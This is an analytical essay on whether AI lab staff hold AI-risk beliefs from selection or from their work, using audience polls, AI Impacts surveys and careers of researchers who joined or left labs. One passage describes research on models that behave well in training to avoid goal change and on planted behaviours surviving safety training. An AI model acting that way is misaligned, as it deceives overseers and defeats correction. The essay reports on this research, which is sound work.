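On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he and Yudkowsky wrote about superintelligent AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

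In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) anonymously polled the audience at the start and end of the event. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 of them gave answers to both polls that could be matched.

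Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose between seven ranges and the median can only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

Luck is a poor explanation for a split of 29 to six. If each person who moved was equally likely to go either way, the result would be less probable than under the best-fitting odds by a factor of

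(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵,

or about 3,700. But the calculation does not reveal why people moved. There was no comparison group, and some may have felt that a higher number was the polite answer after a talk by the author, although the poll was anonymous. Nobody asked them again a month later. Soares was also both the speaker and a co-author of the study.

The people who knew least about the subject moved most.

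| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 20% in the last row represents only two people, so it is weak evidence that experts found the case unconvincing. The rest of the pattern is more reliable and suggests that most of the persuasion happens when people first encounter the arguments. People who join a lab from the AI safety community probably first encountered them years earlier. If they resemble this audience, their estimates will have changed mostly before they applied, and hearing the arguments again from colleagues will have little effect.

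Kestin and Soares asked about earlier exposure only in the second poll, when an hour of hearing how much there was to know may have changed how people judged their past knowledge. With that caveat, exposure had no significant relationship to what people thought when they arrived. Newcomers were about as worried as those who had read a great deal. This appears to contradict Field's result, but the two samples were very different.

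Few people attend a talk arguing that AI will kill everyone unless they find the idea at least plausible. The average estimate on arrival was 50.5%, about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Only four of the 89 respondents at the talk were undergraduates, and half worked outside academia.

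This kind of attendance can hide a real relationship between exposure and concern. Suppose 40% of people who know the arguments are worried, but only 20% of newcomers are. Of those who know the arguments, 10% attend whether or not they are worried, because the subject interests them. Among newcomers, 8% of the worried and 3% of the unworried attend. Out of 1,000 newcomers, 16 worried and 24 unworried people will come, so 40% of the newcomers in the hall are worried, the same share as among people who know the arguments.

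A survey of a lab's staff could mislead in the same way. If almost nobody takes the job without being convinced by the arguments, employees who discovered LessWrong at 16 could look no more worried than those who first read about AI risk the week before their interview. An outsider might then infer that early contact makes no difference, even though people without it had rarely applied.

### AI Impacts and the people who did not reply

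AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that studies the future of AI, ran a much larger survey in October 2023. Its 2,778 respondents had all published the year before in one of six leading AI conferences or journals (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

Researchers in industry and academia both gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. When asked more broadly about the long-run effects of human-level AI, people in industry gave a slightly higher median chance of an extremely good outcome (12.75%, against 10% for academics) and the same 5% chance of an extremely bad one. Working in industry is therefore not by itself associated with more or less fear. But "industry" covers every company whose staff publish papers, and the three labs may differ greatly from the rest.

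Answers varied more with how much researchers had thought about the subject. Those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal gave a median 9% chance of extinction, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little. Grace and colleagues drew no conclusion from this, noting that thinking about a question presumably improves the answer, but that people may think a lot about AI risk because it already worries them.

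Another comparison in the same preprint looks far more striking, but it is almost certainly a mistake. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Yet both groups had a median of 5% on that question, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%.

Somebody most likely swapped two numbers in one column, since the table also gives 41% as the share of those who had thought a lot who put more than 10% on an extremely *good* outcome. With the two exchanged, the shares for an extremely bad outcome become 41% among those who had thought a lot and 34% among those who had thought little. Weighted by group size, they average 38.5%, close to the 38% for the whole survey. The gap would then be seven points instead of 37. That is compatible with the journal version of October 2025,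 in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues still reported that people who had thought more about AI risk gave extremely bad outcomes a higher probability.

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, so those who replied might have had unusual views. To prevent this, Grace and colleagues paid respondents $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and described its topic only as "the future of AI progress". Almost everyone who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that everyone who finished the survey was asked two differently worded questions about outcomes like extinction, so the result does not depend on a small group who chose to answer an alarming question.

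They also compared a random sample of 369 people who replied with 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average, which implies that about 9% of them did. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Weighting the industry answers more heavily would hardly change the medians, because the academics' medians were nearly the same. But this weighting assumes that the industry researchers who replied think like those who didn't, and nobody can check that from job titles and citation counts.

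Only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which is better evidence that the survey had not just attracted people obsessed with the subject. However, the invitations named AI Impacts and linked to its earlier, widely publicized surveys, so some researchers could have guessed what it would ask about.

The direction of any remaining bias is unclear. Field suspected that people interested in AI safety were more likely to answer such surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite possibility, that expert surveys contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Both could be right. The people most excited by AI choose to study it, while anyone certain that the work would end in disaster had good reason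 to do something else. Among those who do study AI, the most worried may be the likeliest to answer a survey about it.

AI Impacts has repeated its survey, so the results also show which beliefs change across the field. ChatGPT launched between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. The median chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016. Researchers at the two conferences covered in both years gave much the same answers as the wider 2023 sample, so the change in who received the survey probably doesn't explain the shift. New evidence seems to have changed researchers' timelines considerably and their fear hardly at all, as one would expect if exposure to the technology affects timelines more than fear.

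AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Judging by the subtitle, the dates researchers expect for advanced AI have probably moved closer again.

None of these samples is representative of the labs. AI Impacts takes its mailing list from published papers, so it leaves out lab researchers who have stopped publishing, and the labs have become more secretive.

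### Counting signatures

An open letter records only agreement. "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter about the speed of AI development, had more than 1,100 signatories at its launch. Even if all of them had worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, they would have been about 13% of the two companies' combined staff of roughly 8,500. The other 87% might have disagreed, been afraid to sign, or never seen the letter.

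Dividing signatures by headcount for each company would not solve the problem, because a high rate at one lab could mean that its staff are more worried or just that their managers don't mind them signing. The difference matters at companies that vet their researchers' papers, as OpenAI reportedly does. Neither a list of names nor a count of believers shows whether people held these views before they were hired.

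### A survey that could settle more of it

An outside organisation could fill the gap in evidence about recruits' earlier beliefs by surveying applicants to several labs when they apply and again one and two years later, including those the labs rejected. It would also need to survey a comparable sample of researchers who never applied. Comparing these groups would separate several of the processes that make staff agree.

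| Comparison | What a difference would indicate |
|---|---|
| Applicants and similar researchers who did not apply | Self-selection |
| Applicants who got offers and equally skilled ones who did not | Screening |
| Initial views of recruits who stayed and recruits who left | Selective attrition |
| Change in recruits' views and change in rejected applicants' views | An effect of working at the lab |

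The rejected applicants matter most, because everybody's views may change while AI improves. Suppose that recruits initially put the chance of AGI within ten years at 60% on average, and rejected applicants put it at 50%. Two years later the averages are 75% and 62%. The recruits' estimate has risen by 15 points, which looks like a lot of persuasion, but the rejected applicants' estimate has risen by 12 without the job. The effect of working at the lab is

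(75 − 60) − (62 − 50) = 3 points.

Of the final gap of 13 points between the two groups, ten were there at the start.

Detecting an effect that small requires a large sample. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, comparing 500 recruits with 500 rejected applicants gives a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a three-point effect would be barely detectable. With groups of seven and 14, like the ones in Field's table, the standard error would be more than nine points. The labs hire enough people, but if only 15% of them agreed to take part, the researchers would need to approach over 3,000 recruits, and more if some dropped out.

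The survey should ask separately about feasibility, scaling, catastrophe and the case for a careful lab, and use the same wording in every round. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would surpass people at all *tasks* by 2047, but the same chance that machines would be able to take over all *occupations* only by 2116. A small change in wording between rounds could affect the answers far more than working at a lab does. The organisers should also ask at the start about earlier exposure to the arguments, and never let recruiters see the answers.

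Applicants may exaggerate their enthusiasm even on a confidential form. A safer method is to survey researchers before they apply anywhere, then wait for the labs to hire some of them. AI Impacts could do this if its respondents agreed to be contacted again, but the sample of new hires would be small. If 1% of its 2,778 respondents joined a frontier lab each year, the sample would include about 55 people after two years.

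Some rejected applicants would take jobs at other labs, which would make the effect of working at a lab look smaller than it is. The organisers would therefore have to record where everyone ended up. They would also have to record each recruit's team, access to unreleased models and shareholdings, because a change in views after joining could come from colleagues, evidence or money.

If such a survey began in 2027, its two-year results would arrive in 2029. It could not record what people believed before they joined DeepMind in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 or Anthropic in 2021. Those beliefs can be recovered only from their writing and from the memories of people who knew them.

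## Individual careers: convinced before joining, convinced by the work, and those who left

Some recruits had been publishing their views on AI for years before they joined a lab, so their careers can show what they thought on a given date, which job they took next, and whether they later changed their minds.

Dated writing is again the best evidence, but the people in this section are far from a random sample, since they wrote essays, won prizes or resigned in public. SignalFire's retention figures suggest that Anthropic now loses hundreds of people a year, and only a handful explain why. Individual careers can therefore show that some people reach the labs' beliefs by a particular route, but not how many do.

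### Convinced beforehand

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who investigated beliefs about AI for Open Philanthropy, completed the report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in April 2021, according to *Carlsmith CV*. He split the question into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones held.

| Step in Carlsmith's 2021 argument | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070 people can build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level | 65% |
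| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. When he announced his move to Anthropic in November 2025, he called the probability that AI would destroy humanity's future "double-digit". He had raised his estimate three and a half years before he worked for a lab, so his fear of AI can't have come from working at Anthropic.

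Open Philanthropy may have influenced Carlsmith's conclusions. It had already staked a lot of money on the ideas he was examining, and it would have been embarrassed if he had concluded that AI risk was negligible. His team tried to guard against this. Carlsmith recalls that they wanted a thoughtful reader who distrusted their staff to be able to follow the reasoning and find the mistakes. Publishing six separate numbers makes that easier, since a sceptic has to say which one is too high.

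He went to Anthropic to help write Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. He acknowledged an important objection, that the most dangerous AI would ignore its instructions, so better instructions might not help much. He thought the work was worth trying anyway, partly because a model could also do terrible harm by obeying badly written instructions, and partly because he wanted to see up close the kind of company he had been writing about.

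Carlsmith's doubts take up more of the essay than his reasons. He wrote that no private company should be able to impose this much risk on everyone alive, and that nobody, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He thought the medical and economic benefits did not currently justify the danger, and that the only acceptable justification was that someone else might build it anyway. He had thus accepted one of the main premises of the careful-lab belief before he applied. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm because he felt worse about a world without it, but he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He also warned that such a comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing.

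One reader commented that the essay read like a complete case for not taking the job. That seems unfair, since Carlsmith replied to each objection. But his replies depend heavily on how Anthropic will act when behaving well requires sacrifice, and he said he was wary of relying on that.

Carlsmith also worried that a lab might be an echo chamber, and that salary and shares could bias his judgement. He promised to keep talking to people with other views and to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave. A year later, The Week's *Anthropic* reported that nearly all of the company's employees were millionaires, which makes such a promise harder to keep.

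His essay is a useful baseline. He wrote that he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than typical Anthropic leaders and staff. If he writes in 2028 that he agrees with his colleagues, readers will know that his views changed and roughly how much, but not whether the cause was evidence or working with those colleagues. He declined to promise that his views would stay the same, since he might learn something.

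In June 2019, Evan Hubinger and four co-authors published *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which described how a model might acquire a goal its developers did not intend and then behave well during training so that they would not change it. He was working with Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, and joined Anthropic in 2023. His experiments there, in which safety training often failed to remove behaviour his team had planted, followed directly from that earlier worry.

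Google DeepMind has hired from the same circles. Victoria Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, in 2014, while she was a doctoral student at Harvard. She joined DeepMind as a safety researcher two years later. Rohin Shah started a newsletter on alignment research in 2018 as a doctoral student at Berkeley. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that advanced AI had about a 90% chance of being safe even without extra work by people like him. He joined DeepMind the following year.

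Shah's remaining 10% was twice Carlsmith's 2021 estimate, though the two were not answering quite the same question, yet AI Impacts interviewed Shah as an optimist. A 10% chance of disaster counts as optimistic in a community where some people think doom is nearly certain, but anyone who gave that number for an ordinary company's main product would sound unhinged.

### Two godfathers change their minds

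Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, are better evidence that exposure to the work changes people's views, because both used to be much less worried.

In 2015 Hinton told The New Yorker that he expected AI to match people no sooner than 2070. In May 2023, as he left Google, he told The New York Times that he had once thought it was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but no longer did. His recollection matches the 2015 interview. He now guessed five to 20 years, without much confidence.

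The abilities of new language models seem to have moved him. Chatbots such as GPT-4 held far more knowledge than any one person, and Google's PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. He had also spent years trying to make computers learn more like brains, assuming this would improve them, but in early 2023 he concluded that the digital method might already be better. Two copies of a digital network can train on different books, then average the changes to their connections so that both have what either learned. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so they pass on knowledge slowly, in sentences.

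Hinton could have made the argument about copies when he joined Google in 2013, but it didn't sound alarming until a machine had learned a great deal. This suggests that the models changed his mind more than the theory did. His view changed before he left, and he said he left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google. He was 75 and had also been thinking of retiring.

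Geoffrey Hinton already expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people when a New Yorker reporter heard him discuss it in 2015. In 2023 he changed his mind about how soon machines might outthink their makers, and so about whether people would remain in charge of them.

Bengio, a professor in Montreal, has never worked at a frontier lab, so colleagues and shares there cannot explain his change of mind. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. That July he told a US Senate committee that he and others had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it might take a few years or a couple of decades. He has said that ChatGPT and fear for his grandson's future were his turning point. In August he wrote that researchers find it hard to accept that their life's work might do great harm.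 Most people would expect a senior scientist to keep a pleasant belief about his own career, so his change of mind deserves more weight than a newcomer's.

Both men already knew the arguments, since they had signed a 2015 open letter on making AI safe and beneficial. They seem to have set the arguments aside until there was an AI system they could apply them to.

Hinton and Bengio are old friends who reacted to the same products within a few months of each other, so their reactions are not independent evidence. LeCun, who then ran AI research at Meta and had all the access he wanted, looked at the same models and kept arguing that language models would not reach human-level intelligence. The chatbots gave all three men evidence about timelines, but how much each changed his view depended on what he already thought the chatbots lacked.

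### A security researcher at two labs

Nicholas Carlini became known for showing that other people's claims about AI did not hold up. In 2018 he and two colleagues examined nine published defences against adversarial examples, the altered images that Sutskever had expected to deal with in a few weeks. Seven relied on the same kind of trick, and the three researchers broke six of those completely and one partly.

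Carlini joined Google's AI research group that year and later became part of Google DeepMind. In August 2024 he published a long list of ways he used language models, arguing that they were not overhyped and that they made him at least 50% faster at writing code for his research. The examples came from his own work, and he gave enough detail for other programmers to try the same tasks.

He moved to Anthropic in March 2025, initially for a year. He said he left DeepMind because its leaders did not support publishing the kind of security and privacy research he thought important. In an essay the same month, he said he would not be surprised if language models outperformed experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they improved only in ordinary ways. Anthropic had hired a well-known researcher who was publicly unsure whether AGI was near and who chose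 the company mostly for what he would be allowed to do there.

Carlini's confidence in the models' abilities has since grown. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, he said he had found more software bugs in the previous couple of weeks than in the rest of his life. He has a reason to exaggerate when promoting his employer's product, but bugs can be counted and the software's owners can check them. This is the sort of change of mind that exposure to the models should produce, since it came through his own field, followed particular results and, on the evidence he has published, concerned what the models can do.

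### What it is like inside

People who have worked at Anthropic say the founders' opinions are hard to avoid there. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the company's culture, including current and former staff. According to Slashdot, Amodei addresses the workforce through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". Staff call themselves Ants. The Post found that the ideas they treat as obvious include that the United States must limit China's AI development and that Claude might be conscious.

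The belief about China may be the best sign of socialisation in any of these accounts. Researchers who train models see evidence about scaling every week, so they could come to agree about scaling through their work. But that work provides hardly any evidence about what American policy towards China should be. If engineers at Anthropic agree about China policy more than engineers elsewhere do, they either learned the view from their colleagues and chief executive or joined the company because they already held it.

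Screening complicates the distinction between staff convinced before joining and those convinced by the work, because applicants who prepare for a culture interview begin learning the company's opinions before they are hired. A copy of Anthropic's careers page archived in May 2022 already mentioned the culture interview, and former employees told the Post that it applied even to back-office jobs. A hiring manager, presumably joking, texted one unsuccessful candidate that it was a bit of an "are you ready for the cult" interview. According to Znews' *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD*, a Vietnamese account of the Post's story, one applicant had to read Amodei's essays on AI's good and bad futures beforehand.

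Staff may also agree more in public than in private. Znews reports that people who had met Anthropic's staff noticed them repeating the positions of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It adds that the company once investigated a leak of his views on taking money from the Middle East and dismissed the person it identified as the source. Anthropic declined to comment. Companies commonly fire people for leaks, but such a firing also discourages other staff from disagreeing openly.

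In *Notes on Anthropic*, his account of several months around the company, the journalist Rowland Manthorpe describes a conversation with the Anthropic researcher Miles McCain after an interview about AI misleading people. McCain mentioned that a former professor of his expected AI to improve the quality of advice enormously. When Manthorpe said he should have brought that up, McCain replied, "That's not the Anthropic way." Manthorpe concluded that the gloom is sincere and comes from the top, and that staff sometimes seem afraid of sounding too positive. Both could be true. McCain knew an optimistic argument and had left it out, so someone who heard only the interview would have overestimated how uniformly worried he was.

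Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Cult of Safety* also reported that people close to the company described a "cult-like atmosphere". Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, told the columnist that anyone taken aside would say they were there to make AI safe. When Meta tried to poach Anthropic's researchers in 2025, Meta's leaders reassured them that the company would move away from releasing its models openly, a practice the researchers considered dangerous. Meta evidently thought this opinion was common enough to be worth addressing.

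Amodei does not accept responsibility for every opinion shared within Anthropic. On 25 November 2026 Axios reported a commonly held view inside the company that people should eventually give up some decisions to superintelligent AI. According to a follow-up by Axios, which Ya Libnan reprinted as *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), an old product presentation described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei answered that he opposed handing government to AI and that the story confused this with letting AI do particular tasks, such as driving a car. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* noted that he did not address his own earlier remarks, including a prediction in late 2024 that AI systems would be "the leaders".

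If Axios's sources and Amodei are both right, many staff hold a view that their chief executive rejects, and his talks and memos did not stop it from spreading. Staff may have persuaded one another. Alternatively, Amodei may have publicly stated a milder version of what he had told staff.

A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had tried to show that careful AI development could succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. This does not address whether staff feel pressure to agree. The critics do not settle the question either, because nearly all of them are anonymous and none of these accounts follows a person who arrived with different views and lost them. The accounts describe a workplace where people would find it easy to change their minds in one direction, but an example of someone who did would be better evidence.

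### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his group had struggled to get enough computing power. He joined Anthropic within weeks.

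Leike studied under Marcus Hutter, as Shane Legg did, and worked at DeepMind before OpenAI. He has worked at all three labs and seems to have had much the same concern throughout, but his opinion of OpenAI changed while he was there.

Daniel Kokotajlo followed a similar course. In August 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI progress, on LessWrong. He joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He also refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, believing this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to departing employees' shares. He did not know it would when he refused, so he risked more for his beliefs than anyone else in this section.

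Kokotajlo told Fortune that August that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety, and that about 16 were left. The company had well over a thousand staff. His figures are one former employee's count, and not everyone who left did so in protest. OpenAI fired one prominent member of the group, Leopold Aschenbrenner, for allegedly leaking information, which he disputed.

### Sharma and Coxon

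Anthropic was supposed to be where such people went. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* compares the February 2026 resignation of Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, with the earlier wave of departures from OpenAI. Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that Anthropic's staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

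The Decoder reads Sharma's resignation letter as a charge that Anthropic had drifted from its principles. His wording is vaguer, since he said he had seen the same failing in himself and in society at large. He also wrote that the world was in peril from a set of connected crises, not only from AI. He seems to have doubted that anyone stays careful under pressure, and the careful-lab belief assumes that a lab can. He gave no estimate of the danger, so his resignation doesn't show whether it had risen.

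Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, then resigned that September and left the industry, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). PBS (2026) reported his complaint that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign rivals than about safety. Fortune (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He told The Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving, and that in the most aggressive scenarios events could be out of control by the end of 2027.

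Some people suspected a stunt before Anthropic's share sale, since talk of doom had helped its image. State of AI found this implausible, because no bank selling shares wants that headline a few weeks before the sale. Coxon's forecast will also be easy to check.

The work may have shaped Coxon's opinion of AI risk. He said in an interview that it was strange to do so little programming himself while building frontier models, according to Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*, and his main fear was of AI systems that develop their successors. A pretraining researcher sees that happen earlier than almost anyone. But there seems to be no public record of his views on AI risk before he joined OpenAI, so he may have arrived worried. His move to Anthropic shows at least that he was choosing between labs by how careful he thought they were.

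Hubinger, by then the head of alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day but kept working there. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also said the risk from existing models was low, which most of the headlines left out.

Coxon, Hubinger and Carlsmith all think the danger is serious and that nobody has an adequate plan. Coxon left, Hubinger stayed, and Carlsmith joined already holding these views. They disagree about what would happen without them, the same question that divided Remmelt Ellen and his critics in the argument over 80,000 Hours' job board. Coxon's posts got more attention in one night than most safety papers ever will, so leaving achieved something, though Anthropic still listed its shares ten weeks later.

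### When the most worried people leave

When staff who are worried about catastrophe resign, as Kokotajlo and Coxon did, the lab's average level of concern falls, unlike when sceptics leave. This can happen even while the remaining staff grow more worried.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees. A hundred of them put the chance of extinction at 30% and the other 900 put it at 5%, so the average is 7.5%. Within a year, half of the worried group resign and the company replaces them with people who say 5%. The average falls to 6.25%, although nobody has lowered their estimate. Now suppose that alarming results also lead everyone at 5% to raise their estimate to 6%. The average is then 7.2%, still lower than at the start. An outsider comparing the two staff surveys would conclude that people with inside knowledge were becoming less worried, even though every employee who changed their estimate had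 raised it.

A researcher who changes labs can lower the average level of concern at both. If staff at one lab put the risk from AI at 6% on average and staff at another put it at 20%, a researcher who puts it at 15% lowers both averages by moving from the first lab to the second. Leike's move could have had this effect, depending on his estimate and his colleagues'.

Nobody knows how large these effects have been, because no lab publishes its staff's estimates over time. The loss of 14 people at OpenAI in 2024 can hardly have changed the company-wide average, but it removed nearly half of the group best placed to object to a particular launch. Those who remained would have found it harder to win an argument.

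People who think AGI is nonsense rarely apply to frontier labs, and neither do people like Nate Soares, who thinks that building superintelligence would kill everybody. Most recruits hold views between these extremes, and those who later become too frightened to continue leave. So staff could largely agree that the danger is serious and still be less afraid, on average, than the people who study it most closely from outside.
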